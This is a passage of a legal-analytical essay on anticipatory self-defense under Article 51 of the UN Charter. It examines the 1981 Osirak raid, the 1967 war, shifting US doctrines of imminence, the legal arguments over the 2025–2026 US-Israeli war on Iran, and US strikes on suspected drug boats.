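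Israel chose June because the reactor was about to start up. The government's statement, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration*, gives two possible dates, early July and early September 1981. Once the reactor was running, the government argued, bombing it would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad, and no Israeli government could contemplate that. (Experts disagreed about how great this risk was.)

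Sigvard Eklund, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, answered the technical points in the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981). He said Iraq had so far received about 12 kilograms of the uranium, and inspectors had accounted for all of it in January. He added that inspectors could easily detect missing fuel, and that an ordinary inspection would reveal a layer of natural uranium big enough to yield a bomb's worth of plutonium in a year. France argued that a country wanting a bomb had simpler ways to get one.

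Blum replied that the inspectors came only three or four times a year, gave notice, and could look only at what Iraq declared. These criticisms were fair, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found a large secret enrichment program that they had missed. But Iraq developed that program after the raid, which may have encouraged it. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (Daragahi, 2021) reports on declassified American documents which suggest that the Europeans building Osirak had already secretly contained Iraq's nuclear ambitions. If so, an alternative to force was already working.

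Israel seems to have stretched the idea of self-defense rather than used it as a pretext. Its air force had rehearsed the raid for months, but in response to the same danger that Israel later named in public. Blum also volunteered the timetable that most damaged his case. Some of Israel's evidence was poor, including a remark by Saddam Hussein that it quoted out of context. Uganda's delegate hinted at an electoral motive, since Israelis were due to vote on June 30. But President Ronald Reagan, whose government joined in condemning the raid, said that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move".

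### One verdict, several reasons

On June 19 the UN Security Council voted 15 to 0 to adopt *Resolution 487* (1981), which condemned the raid as a "clear violation of the Charter". The resolution called on Israel to refrain from such attacks and to open its nuclear facilities to the IAEA, and declared that Iraq was entitled to redress. It imposed no sanctions, and Iraq blamed the American veto for this. In November the General Assembly went further, voting 109 to 2 to call the raid aggression, with Israel and the United States against.

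Resolution 487 does not mention Article 51 or self-defense. That made unanimity easier, because states could condemn the raid without agreeing on when self-defense begins. Spain told the Council that the Charter limits self-defense to cases of armed attack, according to the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981). Britain said that Iraq had not attacked Israel, and added that there was "no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defense", echoing the *Caroline* formula. Britain would have had no reason to add this if only an attack that had already begun could justify force.

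American officials gave more than one reason for their vote. Brian Finucane, in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), quotes a US statement that there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or planned an attack, and that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" is not by itself a sufficient basis for defensive force. Most well-armed states could badly injure a neighbor, so if capacity were enough, rivals could lawfully attack each other at any time.

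But when the US ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained her vote to the Council, she said that Israel had violated the Charter because it had failed to exhaust peaceful means. By that reasoning, the same raid might have been lawful after another year of failed diplomacy, whereas by the capacity reasoning it would still have been unlawful, because the reactor would still not have been an attack. Delahunty (2007) adds in *Paper Charter* that the State Department later told Congress it had reached no conclusion on whether the raid was legal, which is hard to reconcile with Kirkpatrick's statement.

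The capacity principle still had support in the US government in 2003, when William Taft, the State Department's chief lawyer, wrote that a state may not strike another merely because the other "might someday develop an ability and desire to attack it". Ruys, who quotes the line, points out that it comes from an article defending the invasion of Iraq.

### The comparison with June 1967

Israel had also struck first in June 1967, but that time armies stood at its border. In May Egypt moved several divisions into the Sinai, expelled the UN peacekeepers there, and barred Israeli ships from the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Jordan then signed a defense pact with Egypt. On June 5 Israeli planes destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whom Delahunty cites, counts the war as one of only three preemptive wars between states from 1816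 to the mid-1990s.

Lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defense often treat Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as its best modern example. The main dispute is whether Egypt was going to attack, since its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, may have been bluffing. Menachem Begin sat in the Israeli cabinet in 1967 and later ordered the Osirak raid as prime minister. He said in 1982 that Egypt's troop concentrations did not prove Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him. Israel's defenders reply that it had to judge by what it could see and could not keep its reservists mobilized for long.

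Israel's account of the 1967 war also changed. On June 5 it told the Security Council that Egyptian forces had moved first. Later it relied more on the threat from Egypt and on the closing of the Straits of Tiran, which it considered itself an act of war. If the closure was an armed attack, Israel did not need to claim anticipatory self-defense, but lawyers also disagree about whether it was one. The Council called for a ceasefire and did not condemn Israel.

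Even with these doubts, other governments could check some of the evidence in 1967. They could count the divisions in the Sinai and see that the straits were closed. In 1981 Iraq had no force in position and no bomb, and Israel itself estimated that Iraq was years from getting one.

### Two readings of Article 51

The narrow reading, that an armed attack must have begun, rests mainly on the Charter's words "if an armed attack occurs", which would be redundant if a threat alone were enough. The Charter's structure also supports this reading, since it makes the Security Council responsible for threats to the peace. Another concern is abuse. Spain warned in 1981 that preventive action would let a state set itself up as "judge, party and policeman", and Sweden thought Israel's version of self-defense could extend "almost limitlessly" to future dangers.

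China, Mexico and Uganda also argued in 1981 that Article 51 requires an armed attack. Scholars who share this view include Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Hans Kelsen, according to *Anticipatory Self-Defence in the Legislative History of the United Nations Charter*. Ruys is not convinced that a right of anticipatory self-defence survived the Charter, but he would still let a state intercept an attack already in motion, so a navy would not have to wait for a missile to hit.

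The wide reading, which adds imminent attacks, relies on another part of the same sentence, under which nothing in the Charter shall impair the "inherent right" of self-defense. Its supporters argue that the right kept the scope it had before 1945. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* (2026) cites the *Caroline* and Britain's argument, in an 1893 arbitration with the United States over fur seals, that a state may act first in an emergency that leaves no time for diplomacy.

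Supporters also point out that the drafters wrote "if", not "only if". The legal scholar Oscar Schachter traced that choice to the Act of Chapultepec.

Another argument is based on survival. Derek Bowett, a British authority on self-defense, wrote in 1958 that no state can be expected to wait for a first blow that may destroy its ability to resist. Alf Ross, a Danish jurist, pointed out that domestic law lets people defend themselves before a blow lands, and thought this should hold even more strongly between states, which have no effective courts to turn to. Humphrey Waldock and Myres McDougal also took this wide view of self-defense, and Britain and the United States have long supported it.

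The text favors the narrow reading, and Ruys is right to demand evidence from state practice since 1945 before accepting an exception to it. But the wide reading better matches what governments will do under serious threat. The two readings often give the same answer, because an attack that is truly imminent is often already under way. They differ most when an enemy has decided to attack but has not yet acted. The International Court of Justice has left the question open.

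Neither reading helped Israel in 1981. Blum twice quoted Waldock as saying that it would be "a travesty of the purposes of the Charter" to let an assailant strike first. At the end of the debate, Iraq's delegate read out the passage Blum had cut. In it, Waldock wrote that a threatened state must first take the matter to the United Nations, and may act only if the UN fails and the attack becomes "manifestly imminent", within the "strict doctrine of the *Caroline*". Blum had called it absurd to apply the *Caroline* test to nuclear threats, so he was relying on supporters of the wide reading while rejecting the limit they had put on it.

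Most scholars also found the raid unlawful. One of them, Nydell, accepted much of Israel's case, including that Israel credibly believed Iraq wanted the bomb and that it had no peaceful way to stop Iraq from getting one. Nydell still concluded that Israel had acted before any threat was imminent, to keep Iraq from becoming powerful later. Kaplan, a rare defender of the raid, conceded that no attack was imminent but thought the possible destruction of Israel outweighed the lack of imminence.

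Others tried to justify the raid without anticipatory self-defense. The Christian Science Monitor's *A legal defense of the Israeli raid* rests on Iraq's insistence that the two countries were at war. But Uganda argued that bombing another state's territory counts as aggression under the UN's definition whether or not anyone has declared war. D'Amato (1983), in *Israel's Air Strike upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*, argued that Israel had not broken Article 2(4) because it was not trying to take Iraq's territory or end its independence. This reading of the article would legalize almost any bombing raid with a limited aim.

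### How "imminent" loosened

The wide reading limits force only if "imminent" means roughly "about to happen". In September 2002, the George W. Bush administration proposed a looser meaning in its National Security Strategy. Lawyers had traditionally looked for visible preparations, such as armies massing. The administration argued that terrorists and "rogue states" could hide weapons of mass destruction and use them without warning, so the concept of imminence had to adapt. The United States would act first against a sufficiently serious threat "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack.

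No army visibly mobilized before the September 11 attacks, so states cannot always rely on that warning. But a state that does not know when an attack will come may also not know whether one will come. The Bush administration called striking first in such cases "preemptive," although much of what it described was preventive force.

Delahunty, a former Justice Department lawyer, defends a broad right to strike first but accepts that Article 51 of the UN Charter plausibly sets severe limits on it. Delahunty argues that states agreed to those limits because they expected the Security Council to protect them, and that since the Council has hardly ever done so, they should be free to return to the older, wider right. This is more candid than calling a distant threat imminent, but it is an argument for replacing the law, and it would release every state from the limits, including states that the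 United States fears.

Another way to loosen the test is to ask how long a state can still defend itself instead of how soon the attack will come, which is known as the "last window of opportunity" argument. In the *Tallinn Manual* of 2013, a guide to the law on cyber operations, most of the experts accepted a version of this argument on the condition that the attacker is clearly committed to attacking. Without that condition, the window can be any moment after which a rival becomes harder to stop. An article in *JUSTICE* applies the phrase to Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025, describing them as a last chance to keep Iran from assembling nuclear weapons.

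The Obama administration set out its own approach in a report on its legal framework for using force, published in December 2016. It kept the requirement that an attack be imminent, but judged imminence by several factors:

- how immediate the threat is, and how probable an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- how much harm it would do
- whether there will be later chances to act effectively with less harm to others

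A state did not need to know where an attack would happen or exactly what form it would take, as long as it had a reasonable and objective basis for thinking one was imminent. The factors for judging imminence came almost unchanged from a 2012 article by Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, who had written them for attacks by armed groups. They make most sense for such attacks, because a group that has already attacked several times has shown what it intends. Necessity remained a separate condition. Finucane quotes the State Department's Legal Adviser, who said in 2016 that force must be "necessary to address the threat" that gave rise to the right of self-defense.

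### The invasion of Iraq was not the test case

People often mistake the 2003 invasion of Iraq for an application of the new doctrine. The mistake is easy to make because the strategy had appeared six months earlier, and in October 2002 Congress had passed a resolution asserting that the danger from Iraq justified the United States in defending itself. Delahunty lists the invasion among preemptive wars.

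But Washington based its legal case at the United Nations on Security Council resolutions, not on preventive self-defense. In 1990 the Council had authorized force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area. In 1991 it set ceasefire terms that required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction, and in November 2002 it found Iraq in "material breach". The United States argued that the breach ended the ceasefire and revived the 1990 authorization. Many states and lawyers replied that only the Council could decide to resume the war. Because the American argument was about what the Council had permitted, the invasion is weak evidence that even the United States regarded preventive self-defense as lawful.

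### Osirak under each test

The table applies the tests to both of Israel's first strikes, using the facts as Israel presented them.

| Test | Osirak, 1981 | June 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| An attack has begun | Unlawful | Unlawful, unless the blockade was an armed attack |
| An attack is imminent in the *Caroline* sense | Unlawful | Arguable |
| 2002 strategy: a grave threat, at an uncertain time | Probably lawful | Lawful |
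| Last window, with an enemy committed to attack | Unlawful | Depends on Nasser's intentions |
| Last window, with no such condition | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| 2016 factors | Probably unlawful, but arguable | Probably lawful |

The 2002 strategy is the first standard that changes the judgment of the Osirak strike. Israel faced a hostile government that, by Israel's account, was seeking nuclear weapons. Under the strategy, force is no longer ruled out because Iraq was four or five years away from being able to have one. The remaining dispute is over the evidence of Iraq's intentions, most of which is secret.

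The last-window argument depends on which opportunity was closing. Israel had perhaps weeks left to bomb the reactor without endangering Baghdad, but it had years left to stop an Iraqi nuclear attack by diplomacy, by pressure on France and Italy, or eventually by force against another part of the program. It could claim a last chance only by assuming that no options would remain once the easiest one was gone.

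The 2016 factors conflict in this case. The possible harm was enormous, and a later strike might have killed many more civilians. But an attack was neither immediate nor shown to be probable, and Iraq's part in the wars of 1948, 1967 and 1973 was weak evidence of a continuing pattern of attacks. Because the Obama administration did not rank the factors, a government that gave most weight to the scale of the harm could still find the threat imminent.

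A state's enemies can use a looser test too. Spain warned the Council that other countries might follow Israel's example and try to destroy the nuclear capacity that Israel was said to have. Iraq's foreign minister had told the Council that Israel's reactor at Dimona, built in secret with French help, began operating in 1964 and could produce enough plutonium for a bomb every year. If the last-window argument applied without its condition, Egypt could have bombed Dimona in 1963 and claimed self-defense.

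## The war on Iran, 2025–2026

In 1981 no member of the Security Council accepted Israel's claim that it could bomb the Osirak reactor in self-defense years before Iraq might have a bomb. Israel faced the same difficulty in justifying its attack on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, as did the United States when it joined that attack and when it went to war in February 2026. At first the two governments mostly stressed how urgent the danger was. By April 2026 the US State Department no longer relied on the claim that an attack was imminent. It argued that the United States had already been in an armed conflict with Iran, and that a state already in a conflict does not have to show that its enemy has attacked again.

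### Two campaigns and the ceasefires between them

Iran and Israel had already fired on each other in 2024. That April, according to the Council on Foreign Relations overview *Conflict With Iran*, an Israeli air strike killed two Iranian generals at a consular building in Damascus, and Iran responded by firing more than 300 drones and missiles. In October, after Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports, Iran fired 180 ballistic missiles at Israel. Israel then bombed air defenses and missile plants in Iran.

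On June 13, 2025, during nuclear talks between Iran and the United States, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile factories, commanders and nuclear scientists. On June 22, American planes bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired 14 missiles at a US air base in Qatar, reportedly after warning the United States and Qatar, and hurt nobody. A ceasefire on June 24 ended the Twelve-Day War. The Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran* notes that the ceasefire was an oral understanding that settled none of the underlying disputes.

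Talks resumed while the United States assembled its largest force in the Middle East since 2003. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on a much larger scale and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Donald Trump said the aims were to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, keep it from getting a nuclear weapon and end its support for armed groups abroad. He also urged Iranians to take over their government. Iran struck Israel, US bases in five countries, and airports and oil facilities in Gulf states. It also effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. A human rights group has documented 1,701 civilian deaths in Iran, and thirteen American service members have died.

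A ceasefire on April 7 stopped most of the fighting, but the United States began a naval blockade of Iran's ports the following week. In June the two governments signed a memorandum that extended the ceasefire and lifted the blockade, but it broke down within weeks. In July, after Iranian attacks on merchant ships, the United States carried out strikes it called "offensive" and Trump declared the deal "over", according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that, as of December 7, 2026, talks have stalled, the two sides still exchange strikes, and the United States is again enforcing a blockade.

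### What the two governments told the Council

Israel wrote to the Council four days after its first strikes. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, Ambassador Danon (2025) passed on a letter from Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar. Sa'ar argued that Iran's nuclear and missile programs were an "existential and imminent threat", that the operation was the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, and that Israel was fighting in an "ongoing armed conflict". He cited a "critical development" in a secret weapons program but did not say what it was. Other governments could check some of his other claims, such as the missile attacks of 2024.

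The United States reported its strikes on June 27, five days after carrying them out. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025) said the United States had acted in collective self-defense of Israel, to stop Iran from "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon". The letter does not use the word "imminent". It recounts Iranian attacks on Israel and the United States without identifying the one that justified force in June 2025. It mentions an "international armed conflict", but in a passage about Iran and Israel. Collective self-defense depends on the defended state's own right to use force, so if Israel had no such right that June, the United States could not gain one by helping it.

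On March 2, the White House (2026) gave Congress the first formal American explanation of the February 28 attack. It wrote that Iran's missiles "pose a direct threat to and are attacking" US forces. The missiles were attacking US forces by then because Iran was retaliating for the February 28 strikes.

The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), sent to the Council, describes the campaign as "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that the June letter had addressed. But it adds that Iran had chosen armed conflict with Israel "as well", so the United States now had its own conflict with Iran. It still refers to imminence, saying that any analysis of the "imminence, gravity and scope" of the threat must account for decades of Iranian conduct, beginning with the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979.

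Other statements by officials made the claim of an imminent threat hard to defend. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that in "about a year or a year and a half" Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it. That is an argument for preventive force, for acting before it is too late. The director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned on March 17 and wrote that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation". According to the advocacy group DAWN (2026), Pentagon briefers had told congressional staff on March 1 that Iran was not planning to strike US forces unless Israel attacked it first.

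Israel also wrote on March 10, and *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026) gives long extracts. Israel again relied on both a continuing conflict and a shrinking chance to act, saying that Iran would soon have been too strong for any effective defense.

On April 21, Legal Adviser Reed Rubinstein published the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), which is named after the American campaign and is the fullest American legal case for the war. He wrote that the case did not depend on "a theory of imminence". The main argument was now that the war had never stopped. Imminence remained only as context, although he added in a footnote that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack by such a government comes before it gets the weapon.

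### How an old conflict replaces a new attack

Nobody expected the Allies to show that Germany had attacked them again before they landed in Normandy in 1944, because the landing was part of an ongoing war that Germany had started. Rubinstein applies the same reasoning to Iran.

The statement starts from attacks that Iran made or sponsored: rocket attacks on bases in Iraq in 2019, well over 100 attacks on Americans in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024, and the missile barrages against Israel. According to the statement, these attacks gave the United States and Israel a right of self-defense and put both countries in an armed conflict with Iran.

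Rubinstein then argues that the ceasefire of June 2025 did not end the conflict, so it was still under way on February 28, when the United States "resumed" operations. Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, hostilities end when the opposing parties decide to end them and actually do so. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the humanitarian rules of war, looks for a "general close of military operations" after which people can reasonably rule out more fighting. Rubinstein argues that the ceasefire met neither test, because the parties had agreed on nothing permanent and all of them kept planning for more fighting.

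If that is right, the United States did not have to show that Iran had attacked it since June 2025 or was about to. Rubinstein goes further and says that a state in an ongoing conflict need not reassess whether force is necessary and proportionate either. (The statement adds that the campaign would pass both tests anyway, given the scale of the threat.)

So the argument makes it irrelevant what the other side was doing at the time of the strike, which was the question that decided the Osirak debate. To claim self-defense, a government needs only a past attack and a dispute without a formal settlement, and many pairs of hostile states have both. Iran regards the United States and Israel as the aggressors of June 2025, so by the same reasoning it could have attacked American bases without warning at any time that autumn and called it continued self-defense.

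### The objection that it mixes two bodies of law

Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who helped draft such letters, replied in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*. He mainly objects that Rubinstein confuses the law on when a state may start using force (*jus ad bellum*) with the law on how it must behave once fighting has begun (*jus in bello*).

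The law on conduct in war protects prisoners, civilians and the wounded no matter who started the war, so its threshold has to be low. According to the ICRC's commentaries, capturing a single soldier may be enough to create an armed conflict between two states. The low threshold does no harm there, because it triggers only a duty to treat people decently. But if an armed conflict also excused a state from justifying its next attack, the capture of one soldier could lead to a war. Rubinstein borrows the ICRC's test, but the ICRC deliberately takes no position on who may start a war.

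Finucane's best example is Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but nobody serious thinks the full-scale invasion of February 2022 was lawful because it continued that conflict.

Rubinstein's only authority for dropping the tests of necessity and proportionality is a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, one of his predecessors. Egan said that a state lawfully fighting an armed group need not reassess before each action whether an attack is imminent. That statement does not cover necessity, proportionality, or conflicts between states. The Obama administration said in a report that year that necessity and proportionality still limit force in an ongoing conflict when that force could affect other states' rights.

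The facts also weigh against the claim that the war never ended. Rubinstein says the parties made no unilateral declarations of an end to hostilities. But in June 2025 Trump announced the war's "Official END", and that October the State Department listed Israel and Iran among the eight wars he had ended. A footnote in Rubinstein's own statement gives the manual's usual signs that a war is over, including one party's declaration, provided the other stops fighting, and "a simple cessation of hostilities".

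The statement also doesn't settle when the conflict began. It suggests 2019, 2024 "and likely years earlier", or "at the very least" June 2025. If the conflict began in June 2025, Israel and the United States fired first. Even Iran's 2024 barrages followed Israeli attacks on Iranians or their allies. Finucane points out that the statement identifies no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States between the Twelve-Day War and February 28.

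### The case for the defenders

Several military lawyers think this reading of the law gives Iran's methods too much advantage. Iran often acts through groups it arms and trains, which attack at intervals, and each attack is too small to justify a large response. If lawyers judge each attack separately, a state can be attacked for decades without gaining the right to stop the government responsible. Kenneth Watkin, formerly the Canadian forces' senior military lawyer, makes this argument in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*. Watkin cites the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut, an estimated 600 Americans killed in Iraq by militias that Iran had equipped, and years of attacks on US bases. Watkin also argues that a ceasefire pauses a conflict without ending it, and that the attack of February 28 therefore continued an existing conflict.

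The law professors Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie reach a similar conclusion in a *Washington Post* article, which Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer, quotes in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*. They write that Iranian attacks triggered the American right of self-defense, and that this right lasts until Iran's "willingness or capacity to continue such aggression ends". A state with this right does not need to justify each attack separately.

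Dunlap supports this with the accumulation of events doctrine, under which a chain of small incidents can amount to an armed attack. Tom Ruys, who doubts that a state may strike first at all, found that several states, including Iran, had relied on the doctrine and that the International Court of Justice had implicitly endorsed it. The defenders also address Iran's responsibility for the groups it supports. The Court held in its Nicaragua judgment that arming a group is not itself an armed attack, but that "substantial involvement" in the group's attacks can be. Watkin thinks Iran's support qualifies. Finucane replies that the US government has not shown such involvement in the attacks it lists.

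Dunlap also argues that the threat was imminent, if imminence includes how terrible an attack would be and whether there will be another chance to stop it. The best evidence for this is the uranium. By June 2025 Iran had about 970 pounds enriched to 60 percent, which could be brought to weapons grade in days. Iran then expelled the inspectors, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said he could no longer be sure where the material was. In 1981, by contrast, inspectors had accounted for all of Iraq's fuel. Dunlap's point about Iran's air defenses is weaker. Israel had wrecked many of them in 2025, which made 2026 a convenient time to attack but did not make Iran more dangerous.

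The remaining justification, the killing of thousands of Iranian protesters in January 2026, would be a reason to rescue Iranians rather than a claim of self-defense. Dunlap compares the war to NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia over Kosovo, which an independent commission called "illegal but legitimate". He concedes that the responsibility to protect never became a legal authority to intervene without Security Council approval.

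The defenders' argument is persuasive while a campaign of attacks lasts, because a state under repeated fire does not have to treat every rocket as a new dispute. But Watkin does not accept Rubinstein's last step. He thinks necessity and proportionality probably apply throughout a conflict, and he asks what had changed since Trump said in 2025 that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" the nuclear threat. He also asks why security would require regime change or surrender. So even under the most careful version of the ongoing-conflict argument, the United States had to show that war was necessary in February 2026.

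The weakest part of the United States' case is its claim, in the March letter, that it had "attempted and exhausted" peaceful measures. Shortly before the attack, Omani mediators said that technical talks would continue the following week. Dunlap's side answers that decades of talks had changed nothing, but the 2015 nuclear deal required Iran to cut its enriched uranium by 98 percent and admit inspectors, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

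Israel's claim, like its claim in 1981, looks expansive rather than pretextual. Its leaders have described the same danger for years, and Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israeli territory. The American claim is harder to classify. A change of argument does not prove bad faith, since lawyers may look for a better legal ground for an action their government sincerely considers defensive. Still, the State Department did not drop imminence as a ground until more than seven weeks into the war, and Trump's call for a new government in Tehran goes beyond stopping attacks. Finucane infers from Trump's public remarks and press reports that Trump wanted to repeat the quick success of the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. No internal records that could confirm or refute this have become public.

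### "Ongoing" in April, "terminated" in May

Ten days after Rubinstein wrote that the conflict "continues to this day", Trump told Congress that the hostilities that began on February 28 "have terminated". In his letter of May 1, quoted in Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026), he reasoned that neither side had fired on the other since the ceasefire of April 7. This helped him at home because May 1 was also his deadline under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires a president to end hostilities within 60 days if Congress has not authorized them.

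Rubinstein's statement makes the two positions hard to reconcile. A lawyer could argue that "hostilities" in an American statute means active combat, while an "armed conflict" in international law can outlast it, but the statement takes its test for the end of a conflict from a passage in the *Law of War Manual* about the end of "hostilities". It also says that the ceasefire of June 2025, which lasted about eight months, was too unstable to end the conflict. The ceasefire that Trump relied on was less than four weeks old, and the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports. PBS's *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* reports that Trump called the Iranian threat "significant" in the same letter. In a letter published by Senator Kaine's office, senators wrote that Trump's claim that hostilities had ended was false because the blockade was itself a hostile act.

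Claiming that the war was still going on meant that the United States did not have to show the Security Council a new Iranian attack, while claiming that it was over meant that Trump did not have to ask Congress for permission. Finucane had already pointed out that the two claims conflicted. If the war had been going on since June 2025, the 60 days had run out long before February.

The June memorandum made the continuing-war theory still harder to defend. According to the Washington Examiner's *Timeline*, it declared an "immediate and permanent termination" of military operations. The theory can justify the July strikes only if the conflict continued despite that declaration, and then it is hard to see what could have ended it short of a peace treaty or a surrender. If the declaration did end the conflict, the strikes needed their own justification, perhaps Iran's attacks on shipping.

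### Iran's claim, and where it went too far

Iran invoked Article 51 as soon as the bombing began. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote to the UN Security Council that Iran would use its right of self-defense until the aggression stopped completely, according to L'Orient Today's *At the UN, Tehran condemns strikes on Iran*. Iran Watch records that at the Council's emergency meeting, Iran's delegate declared all bases and assets of the "hostile forces" in the region legitimate military objectives.

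Iran had the easier case for self-defense. It did not need a theory of imminence or of continuing conflict, because two states had just bombed it and killed its head of state. But its case was complicated by the fact that many of its targets were American bases in countries that said they were not at war with it. The UN's definition of aggression does cover a state that lets another use its territory to attack a third, and on March 18 Iran complained to the Security Council about US attacks from the territory and airspace of Kuwait (UN record of Iran's Mission to the United Nations, *Letter dated 18 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative*, 2026). Iran had a serious argument for hitting any base from which American forces launched attacks, but no comparable argument for hitting Gulf states' civilian airports and oil facilities.

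The Council sided with the Gulf states in Resolution 2817 of March 11, which condemned Iran's attacks as "egregious" and affirmed the right to respond to them in self-defense, according to the Center for Israel Education. The resolution had 136 co-sponsoring countries, according to *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight days after the resolution, Qatar was still reporting attacks. The Council did not condemn the American and Israeli attack that had started the war, and the United States could have vetoed a resolution that did.

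Britain tried to limit its help to defense. It first refused to let the United States use its bases for the war, but after an attack on a British base in Cyprus, it allowed their use for "specific and limited defensive action" against Iranian missile sites that were firing at its allies. A strike on a launcher can protect people under fire, but it also helps an attacker by destroying its victim's means of striking back, and Britain could not separate the two effects. Eghtesad Online's *Iran rejects UK's self-defense excuse for complicity with US* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador rejected the British claim on March 8 and said that taking part would itself be aggression. Watkin also finds the distinction between defensive and offensive action strained, since Britain would be in an armed conflict with Iran either way.

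### What the duty to report checks

Most of the evidence in this dispute exists because Article 51 requires states to report what they do in self-defense. According to Just Security's study of the practice, Mexico told other governments in February 2025 that states had invoked the article at least 78 times since 2021, a marked increase over earlier years.

The Charter does not specify what a report must contain, and the contents vary widely. When several countries bombed the Islamic State group in Syria between 2014 and 2016, the United States and Canada explained their legal theory, while Britain and France said little more than that Iraq had asked for help. Russia attached a speech by Vladimir Putin to its report on the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. India described its May 2025 strikes on Pakistan in the language of self-defense but sent the Council no formal report.

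The Council does not have to meet to review a report, and its members' legal advisers may discuss a letter informally and take no further action. The United States held the Council's rotating presidency in March 2026, so Ambassador Michael Waltz was both the signatory of the March 10 letter and, as Council president, its addressee.

The letters have still been useful to critics. The June 2025 letter is public, and it describes a conflict between Iran and Israel and calls the strikes "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme", so readers can see how much the claim had grown by March. A government that has to put its reasons in writing risks contradicting them later. Written reasons allow a check only on consistency, and only when somebody compares the documents.

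The UN Charter requires states to report acts of self-defense to the Security Council, but this duty includes no check on whether their reasons are true. Adlai Stevenson reported the second Gulf of Tonkin attack to the Council within a day, although the attack had not happened. The duty also applies only after a state has used force, so it cannot stop an attack. Reports are due "immediately" under the Charter, but the United States took ten days to report its 2026 campaign.

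Frequent reporting can even help a government stretch its claim. Rubinstein cites letters that the United States sent the Council years earlier as support for a long-running conflict with Iran. (The statement counts nine and lists ten.) The United States wrote each letter to justify a particular use of force, mostly against militias in Iraq and Syria, and the Council never ruled on whether those justifications were valid. Other states therefore have reason to object as soon as such a letter appears, but Mexico complains that reports are hard to find and that states outside the Council often cannot react in time.

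The proposed reforms deal with parts of this problem. A Council working group could write guidelines on what a report should contain, when it is due and how the Council should respond, and the Council could adopt them by consensus. UN staff could post each report in a public database as it arrives. States could brief the Council in public after sending a letter. The Security Council, or the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on the scope of Article 51.

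The guidelines would be most useful if they required a state to specify which armed attack it is responding to, when the attack happened, who carried it out, and what would end the defensive action. In its letter of March 10, the United States did not clearly answer any of these questions for the months after June 2025. Requiring answers would have made the gap obvious on the first day to every reader, not just specialists. But the United States could have left the answers blank and kept bombing, and it could have blocked the guidelines themselves, since they need consensus.

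## US strikes on suspected drug boats since September 2025

Since September 2, 2025, the US military has been killing people on small boats that it says carry drugs, first in the Caribbean and then also in the eastern Pacific. The Trump administration has claimed self-defense, as President Trump did after the first strike. Iran had fired missiles at Israel and at American bases before the United States claimed self-defense against it, but no one has shown that the people on the boats fired at anyone. Two months after the first strike, Trump's officials argued that the law limiting unauthorized wars does not cover the strikes because the boats cannot hurt any American forces.

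### The campaign

On July 25, 2025, Trump authorized military force against foreign criminal groups that his administration had designated terrorist organizations. On August 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered strikes on suspected drug boats, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on board first. This chronology comes from *Opinion & Order* by Engelmayer (2026), a federal judge hearing a lawsuit over the administration's legal advice.

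A US military strike on November 30, 2026, killed six people and was the 73rd the military has disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Another on December 5 killed two, bringing the total dead to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). The military has carried out most of the strikes with drones launched from naval ships.

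The military has disclosed very little about the people it killed. It gave no names or nationalities for the six people killed on November 30. After the December 5 strike, US Southern Command wrote that "confirmed intelligence" had revealed the boat's part in drug trafficking, but it gave no evidence of drugs, according to Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026). The intelligence may be accurate, but nobody outside the government can check it.

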